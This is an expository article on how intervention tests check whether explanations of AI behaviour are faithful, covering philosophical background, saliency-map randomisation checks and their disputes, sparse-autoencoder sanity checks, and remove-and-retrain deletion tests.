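# Intervention tests for whether an explanation gives an agent's real reasons

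## What it takes for an explanation to give the real reasons

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program or a language model that orders supplies. People explain an agent's behaviour with heatmaps laid over an input image, ordinary sentences, the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, or diagrams of its internal computation. Each kind of explanation implies that a particular feature, goal or piece of information caused the action. An intervention test changes that supposed cause and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

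### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation names what produced the behaviour, and a plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, engineers can take a program that makes decisions and attach a second program trained on explanations written by people. The second program will produce sensible paragraphs, but nothing ensures that they describe how the first program reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the program's reasoning.

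Human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. If people could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness is not a reliable measure either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) classes the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

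Measuring faithfulness is harder, since nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Researchers rely on proxies, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against expecting a yes-or-no answer. Explanations lose information because they simplify, and a determined critic will always find some input on which an explanation goes wrong. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

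### Two corridors

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels from a loading dock to an office and can take either of two corridors. In all 100 runs it takes the north corridor, which is shorter and also better lit, because a bright lamp stands in it. One engineer says the robot prefers short routes, and another says it prefers light. Both explanations fit every run, and they would fit a thousand more runs in the same building just as well. A confounder is something that varies along with the supposed cause and could produce the effect instead. Light is a confounder for the first engineer's explanation, and length is one for the second's.

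Now someone moves the lamp to the south corridor. The robot should keep going north if it prefers short routes, but switch to the south if it prefers light. Suppose it goes north in 98 of the next 100 runs. The light explanation fails for this layout, and the short-route explanation has passed a test that it could have failed. This doesn't prove the short-route explanation, because a robot that had merely learned to turn left at the dock would produce the same 98 runs. Adding a barrier that made the north corridor the longer one would distinguish between these two explanations. The result also doesn't rule out any influence from light, since the robot might use light to choose between corridors of equal length.

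Suppose instead that the robot goes north in only 12 runs. Then its choice depended mostly on light, or on something that moved with the lamp, and the explanation that it preferred short routes was plausible but not faithful. A result near 50 is harder to interpret, because both factors may influence the choice, or the unfamiliar layout may have disrupted the robot's usual way of choosing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an algebraic version of the problem that can be applied to the corridors. Let *X* be how short a corridor is, *Y* how bright it is and *Z* how strongly the robot favours it. Suppose that builders light short corridors better, so that *Y* = *aX* + *U*, where *U* stands for everything else that affects brightness. In one model of the robot, both features affect its preference, so *Z* = *bX* + *cY* + *V*, where *V* stands for the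 remaining influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a second model, *Z* = *dX* + *W*, where *d* = *b* + *ac* and *W* = *cU* + *V*. Brightness does not appear in this equation for *Z*, but the two models imply the same correlations among *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Their predictions differ only when somebody sets the brightness by hand. Raising *Y* by one unit in this way changes *Z* by *c* in the first model and has no effect on *Z* in the second.

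Much work on explanation nevertheless assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out. A robot that seeks short routes and a robot that seeks light would violate it on all of the first 100 runs, because they would behave the same way for different reasons. Other pairs are harder to tell apart. A robot that measures both routes on a map and a robot that looks up the answer in a stored table might agree in every building anyone could construct, in which case only an edit inside the machine could distinguish them.

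### What makes an edit an intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that a successful explanation traces what an outcome depends on, which means how it would have differed in a counterfactual, a case that differs from the observed one in a specified respect. Not every way of producing such a case will do. An intervention sets one thing to a chosen value while leaving the other causes of the outcome alone. Woodward's later definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, turns this into four conditions on an intervention on a cause *X* with respect to an effect *Y*:

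1. The intervention alone fixes *X*. Whoever tests the light must override the timer that normally controls the lamp.
2. It does not reach *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. If the technician trails the lamp's cable across a corridor and the robot avoids cables, the test fails this condition.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects *Y* by another route. A technician who moves the lamp only at busy hours will confuse light with crowds.
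4. It leaves the other causes of *Y* at their existing values, apart from any that lie on the path from *X* to *Y*.

In the standard example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts storms without causing them. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is the chance of a storm given that someone observes a low needle. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the chance given that someone pushes the needle down, which equals the ordinary chance of a storm. For the robot, the effect of the lamp's position is P(north | do(lamp north)) − P(north | do(lamp south)), with the rest of the building unchanged.

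Real edits rarely meet all four conditions fully, so testers add a matched control, which is an edit of the same size and kind to something the explanation treats as irrelevant. The technician could leave the lit lamp in the north corridor and carry a second lamp of the same model, switched off, along the same path to the south. Suppose moving the lit lamp cuts the north runs from 100 to 12, and moving the dark one cuts them to 97. Light then accounts for most of the drop. If moving the dark lamp instead cut them to 15, the robot would be reacting to the lamp as an object or to the disturbance of moving it, and the light explanation would lose nearly all its support.

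An edit can test whether a factor is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The factor is necessary in a given setting if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to a case that lacks it produces the behaviour. A factor can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a robot goes north whenever the north corridor is either shorter or brighter, and in one building it is both. If the lamp there goes out, the robot still goes north because the corridor is still shorter, so light was not necessary in that building. But where the corridors are equally long and equally bright, adding a lamp to the north one would be sufficient to send the robot north. A tester who only removed factors would wrongly conclude that light never affects the robot's choice.

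In general, the tester states the explanation precisely enough that it could turn out wrong, uses it to predict what should happen after a particular edit, and makes only that edit. The tester then runs a matched control and compares how often the behaviour occurs in the original, edited and control runs. Rates matter because many systems behave partly at random, so a single changed action proves little. Some edits also put a system off-distribution, in conditions unlike those in its training, where its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

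### Causes and reasons

Passing such a test shows that something caused the action, but not that it was a reason for it. For example, a language model that buys office supplies might pick vendor A, but switch to vendor B when a stray blank line is added to its instructions. The blank line caused the switch, but it has no content that bears on which vendor is better, and nobody would offer it as the model's reason. Price is a more plausible reason. If the model chose A for its low price, then making B cheaper than A should switch the choice to B, and writing the same prices in words instead of digits should not change the choice. An operative reason is a belief, goal or piece of information that helped produce the action, so that changing it would change the action in the way its content leads us to expect.

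According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Donald Davidson did most to overturn that consensus. His 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), analyses a reason for acting as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting the room lit, together with a belief that this action is of that kind, such as believing that the switch turns on the light. His argument concerns what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. A driver may know that raising an arm would signal a turn, but raise it to wave to a friend. Both reasons may make the action look sensible. Davidson held that the reason the driver acted on differs from the other in having caused the action, and he saw no other satisfactory account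 of the difference.

It is not enough for a reason to cause the matching action, because it can do so in the wrong way. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes Davidson's best-known case. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the very action they gave him reason to perform, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and admitted that his account of acting with an intention was incomplete and unsatisfactory. One reply Speaks lists is that in ordinary action the reasons continue to guide what the person does.

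A simple intervention test gives the wrong verdict on the climber. If his wish to be rid of the weight is removed, his nerves settle and his grip holds, so the test counts the wish as his reason. The idea of guidance suggests a second edit, which is to clip the rope to his belt so that letting go no longer frees him. A man acting on the wish would reach for the clip, while the unnerved man would lose his grip as before. The delivery robot raises a version of the same problem. Glare from the lamp might blind one side of its camera and make it veer towards the light, so moving the lamp would change the robot's path even if it had no preference for light. If a crate were in the way, a robot that sought light would go round it, while a dazzled one would probably drive into it. Evidence for a reason therefore has to include edits varied enough to show the behaviour adjusting as the reason would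 require.

### Why asking is not enough

People asked for their reasons can give the wrong ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several experiments in which this happened. In one, 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" before naming a detergent and answering similar questions. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to bring to mind, such as the detergent Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never cited the pairs unprompted, and gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide.

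Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When Maier casually set a cord swinging, most of those who had been stuck soon thought of making a pendulum. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

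Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer questions about why they acted as they did from general theories about plausible causes, and are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Their own predictions of which factors would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They conceded that the factors they varied may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so a subject who named something else may have been naming a more important cause.

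Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate than the person, which suggests that the reports drew on some inside knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself. That may well answer the study's challenge to introspection, but the shoppers' explanations were still claims about causes, and they left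 out one that mattered. Self-reports vary in quality, and it took experiments to find out how good they were in each case, so an AI system's account of itself should be held to at least as high a standard.

### Where to make the edit

Most of the systems in these tests are neural networks, programs that turn input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's settings, called weights, over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are called activations, and a tester can read and overwrite them.

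The edits range from changes outside the agent to changes inside it. The simplest check on a heatmap is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the heatmap changes. A stricter one is to delete the features that the heatmap highlighted and retrain the model without them. Researchers test game-playing agents by moving or removing objects in the game world, and language-model agents by altering the situation described to the model. They can also rewrite the reasoning that a model produces before it answers, to see whether the answer depends on it. Inside the network, they swap activations between two runs, test a proposed account of the whole computation, and steer the model by adding or removing a chosen activation pattern.

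## Randomising the model to test a heatmap

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. On an X-ray, it should be brightest over the areas that most influenced the model's diagnosis. The easiest check on such a map is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the map again for the same X-ray. This erases everything the model learned, so if the map looks the same afterwards, it can't show what the model had learned.

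### How a saliency map works

An image classifier takes an image *x*, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a score *S* for each class it can recognise, such as "corn" or "dog". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so the map consists of the model's weights and changes whenever they change.

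Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy. The gradient can also be close to zero where a score has levelled off, even if the pixel did a lot to raise it. Several other methods try to fix these problems:

- Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, giving *x* ⊙ ∂*S*/∂*x*, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually all black, to the real one. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.
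- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. At each ReLU the method also discards negative gradients, which gives a cleaner picture but no longer the true gradient.
- Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids *A*ᵏ, each recording where some visual pattern appears. It weights each grid by *α*ₖ, the average gradient of the score over that grid's cells, and keeps the positive part of the sum, max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

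### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on these methods. For the weight test, they computed a map from a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this, randomising one more layer each time and moving down from the output, until all the layers were random. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. Their largest network, Inception v3, had been trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and they randomised it in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images.

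They compared the maps using four measures. The first two are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. One version keeps the signs of the scores and the other ignores them, since a pixel can count against a class as well as for it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a calibration, they compared pure noise with the gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

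The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, so both methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because, across all the networks and datasets, their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The appendix adds a medical example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights.

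The results for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Without signs it stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomisation. Even Grad-CAM's pass depended on the measure, because by SSIM on ImageNet its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

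### Shuffling the labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those images. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap for a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

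The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many signs flipped in the integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, but the digit remained clearly visible. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations from a working model.

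### Why the picture survives

Suppose a model has two input features, with values (10, 0). The trained model's gradient is (0.2, 0.9) and the randomised model's is (0.5, 0.3). Gradient-times-input gives (2, 0) for the trained model and (5, 0) for the random one. Both maps rank the first feature above the second, although the model has changed completely, because multiplying by the zero input removes the second feature's gradient. The plain gradient does reflect the change, since it ranks the second feature first in the trained model and last in the random one. If the random gradient had been (−0.5, 0.3), gradient-times-input would have given (−5, 0), and a viewer who ignored signs would still have seen the same picture. An MNIST digit is the same case with 784 features, most of them black background pixels with a value of zero.

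A different mechanism makes some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed the two side by side, and the guided backpropagation maps were the most similar. They traced the resemblance to the architecture by analysing a one-layer network that slides a single 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are switched on. The same ones are on throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge stand out even when the filter is random. People also expect a classifier to use an object's edges, so such a map is plausible whether or not it is faithful.

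### Disputes over the measurements

The argument about signs began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly's (2018) note on that paper traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis, which were counting black pixels and dropping the signs of the pixel scores. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly zero whatever the network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two random lists of positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they dropped the signs but counted only the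 non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4, which is what multiplying the same image by two unrelated random gradients would produce.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed this by reporting the correlations both ways, and it did not list integrated gradients among the failures. It kept its point about human viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the picture, not the numbers. So the numbers behind an integrated-gradients map depend on what the network learned, but the usual way of drawing them hides much of that dependence.

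Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a confounder in the choice of task. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it because the digit is the answer. The two maps will then match even if the method tracks the model perfectly. To separate the method from the task, Yona and Greenfeld proposed averaging the change in the map over the different tasks *t* that an image could belong to:

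Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [*E*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *E*(*x*; *M*′)] · P(*t* | *x*)

Here *M*ₜ is a model trained on task *t* and *M*′ is a random one. They then built tasks where they knew what a correct map should show. In one, a network saw pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to name the item that belonged to a fixed group, which included espresso. Maps from the random network lit up both halves, while maps from the trained network lit up only the espresso. Guided backpropagation showed this difference as well as the plain gradient did. The evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model.

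Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more faults, one in the similarity score and one in the order of randomisation. The SSIM of two maps *A* and *B* contains the factor

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of two matching patches, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances and *C* is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which brings the whole score close to zero. A method that painted random dots would therefore look superbly sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics much like noise, so the measure favours gradient methods over smoother ones for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

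Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can, so an accurate map should leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the network was still doing much the same thing, a faithful map should have changed little.

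Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, replacing the most highly scored patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recording how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the weight test. The occlusion test can't settle which ranking is right, because blurring also has a flaw: it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Binder and colleagues concluded that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

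### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offered two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradient methods did worse under this version, and the largest gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair drops the comparison of maps altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

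*q* = (*ξ*(*ê*) − *ξ*(*e*)) / *ξ*(*e*)

where *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map from the random network, and *ξ* is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, *q* is 0.25. The reasoning is that a network with nothing to go on should give a map with less information in it.

This entropy test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 finding. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so all ten pass if a map only has to depend on the weights. The entropy test is not reliable enough to rank the methods either, since in some settings it ranked purely random maps above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

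Despite these disputes, a failure still shows that the heatmaps for the tested images do not depend on what the network learned, provided the tester randomised the whole network, confirmed that its outputs changed and used images on which a trained and an untrained network should differ. Those maps cannot be evidence of why the network gave its answers, though the method may still work on other kinds of image. Developers still run the check on new designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own image classifier layer by layer and reported that the maps changed a great deal.

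### What a pass leaves open

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method can easily meet it without explaining anything. For example, a program could convert a network's weights into a long string of digits and use them to scatter bright dots over the image. Any change to the weights would move all the dots, so the program would pass with a nearly perfect score even though the dots have no connection with the network's decision.

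A method can pass the randomisation test and still point to the wrong feature. If the two-feature model from earlier is linear with weights (0.2, 0.9), its output for the input (10, 0) is 2, all of it from the first feature. Setting the first feature to zero would bring the output down to zero, while setting the second to zero would change nothing, since it is zero already. The gradient map passes the test because its ranking reverses when the weights change, but it gives the higher score to the second feature. It correctly shows which feature would raise the output most if increased slightly, but not which feature produced the output. Gradient-times-input keeps the same ranking when the weights change, so it appears to fail the test, but it gives the higher score to the feature that produced the output.

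The test can't catch this because it only changes the model's weights and compares the resulting maps. Testing how the model responds to a change in the highlighted feature requires editing the input, for example by deleting the highlighted pixels.

### The same check on newer tools

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from AI research, in which a method finds an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's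 activations) could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

Some recent work concerns sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ is feature *j*'s direction and *z*ⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. To check whether the features mean anything, researchers often have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it, then test whether the description predicts which other texts will activate it.

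Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word. The scores dropped nearly to chance, so the scoring method could distinguish structure from noise. The structure in the random copies probably comes from the text itself, since a random network still responds consistently to the same word. The range of words each feature responded to was a simpler measure that did separate the trained models from the random copies. Features in the random copies tended to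 respond to one word or a handful, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore criticise the scores and do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for these tools, supports that reading. On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, autoencoders from the trained model scored only slightly higher than those from a random one on automatic descriptions, but far higher on most of the tests that use labelled concepts. The random model's autoencoders did better on one test, which checks whether removing features disrupts a single targeted concept. Comparisons like these need care because a probe on the random model's raw activations reached 84% accuracy, against 94% for the trained model.

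Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the sparse autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Their restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on automatic descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They also matched them on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), where the aim is to make a model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French. These close matches come mostly from a version whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so training could change it considerably. With directions completely fixed at random, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for directions that were not fitted to the model, so a successful edit is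 weak evidence that the model itself uses the edited feature.

Tests that swap activations can produce false positives too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) matched the steps of a proposed algorithm to a language model's activations, then checked whether swapping activations changed the output as the algorithm predicted. When the matching could be arbitrarily complicated, the predictions were 100% accurate even for language models with random weights. In that case the matching itself performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the model.

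*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making the comparison with a random network a formal statistical test. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on, say, 20 randomised copies. If the trained network beats all 20, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether a finding depends on that block, and analysing a partly trained copy shows whether the finding was already there early in training. The paper calls all this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network can all clear it.

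## Deleting the flagged features and retraining

If a heatmap picks out the pixels that produced a model's answer, removing those pixels should change the answer. A deletion test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's performance falls. It can catch heatmaps that pass a randomisation check but highlight the wrong pixels.

### Deletion without retraining

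With text, researchers usually take two measurements, which Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, set out as follows. Let *f* be the model's confidence in its original answer to a text *x*:

Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the flagged words)

Sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the flagged words alone)

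Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Deleting the flagged words lowers its confidence to 35%, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only the flagged words lowers it to 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model relied on the flagged words, and low on sufficiency, because those words alone were nearly enough to produce its original confidence.

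A model may fail on a review with missing words, or a photograph with grey blotches, because it wasn't trained on such inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. When random deletion does this much damage, almost any heatmap would look good on the test.

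### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy and named the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues made separate versions with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
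3. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the result over five such networks.
5. Repeat the process with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by an edge detector, neither of which uses the network at all.

A better heatmap should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after they replaced 90% of the pixels and retrained the network.

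| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
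| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels that its gradient version ranked highest left accuracy at 83.14%, barely below the accuracy on intact images. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their average.

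The signs of the scores explain part of the poor performance, as they did in the randomisation tests. A ranking from most positive to most negative puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom, so they aren't deleted even if they mattered a great deal. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the three basic methods did slightly better than random, but still far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They didn't explain why those two methods succeeded, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

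### When the new model finds another source

A more basic weakness of ROAR is that it scores a different network from the one that produced the heatmap. Suppose a hospital's records list the same blood-test result in both a laboratory column and a doctor's summary column. Either column is enough to choose between two equally common diagnoses with 90% accuracy. A model uses only the laboratory column, so a faithful explanation flags that column.

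Blanking the laboratory column without retraining lowers the model's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. With retraining, the new model learns to use the summary, and accuracy returns to 90%. ROAR therefore gives the worst possible score to the faithful explanation, which flags the laboratory column. It gives the same score to an explanation that flags the summary, which the original model never used, and to one that flags the patient's room number. An explanation that flags both columns gets the best score, although half of it is false. ROAR measures which columns hold information about the diagnosis, and the original model used only one of them.

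Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature was deleted, so they recommended deleting different amounts and looking for a sudden drop. Such a drop can reveal that the records contain redundant features, but it can't show which of them the model used. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, similarly describes ROAR as an indicator of the key features in a dataset, in contrast to deletion tests that measure one particular model.

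The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrate the problem too. Each example has 16 features, generated by

*x* = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10

and the label is whether *z* is positive. The vector **a** is zero except in four places, so only four features carry any trace of *z*. All 16 contain the random quantity *η*, in amounts set by **d**. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 features without *z* as the most important, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing those features quickly damaged a linear model. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 had gone, and they took this as the correct verdict.

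That conclusion is correct about the data, but the best linear model generally does give weight to those 12 features, because they record *η* and so help the model subtract it from the four that matter. Removing them spoils the subtraction. The early drop therefore reflected a computation the original model really performed, and retraining hid this because the new model could cancel *η* using the four remaining features.

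A drop in accuracy after retraining is more informative about the original model than no drop. If the best possible model trained on the remaining pixels reaches only 60% accuracy, and the original reached 77%, the original must have used something in the deleted region. The drop doesn't show which part it used, and the argument fails if the altered images are just harder to train on.

Hase and colleagues wanted a test that uses a single model. They reject the idea that a drop without retraining has an unclear cause, because the tester replaced some features of the input and that changed this model's prediction. Their objection is to what shaped the prediction. Suppose a network has learned to label single words as positive or negative, and the tester replaces a word with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. The network's answer depends largely on its random starting weights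 and on settings its designer chose. So does any importance score that uses the answer, although people expect such a score to reflect what the network learned.

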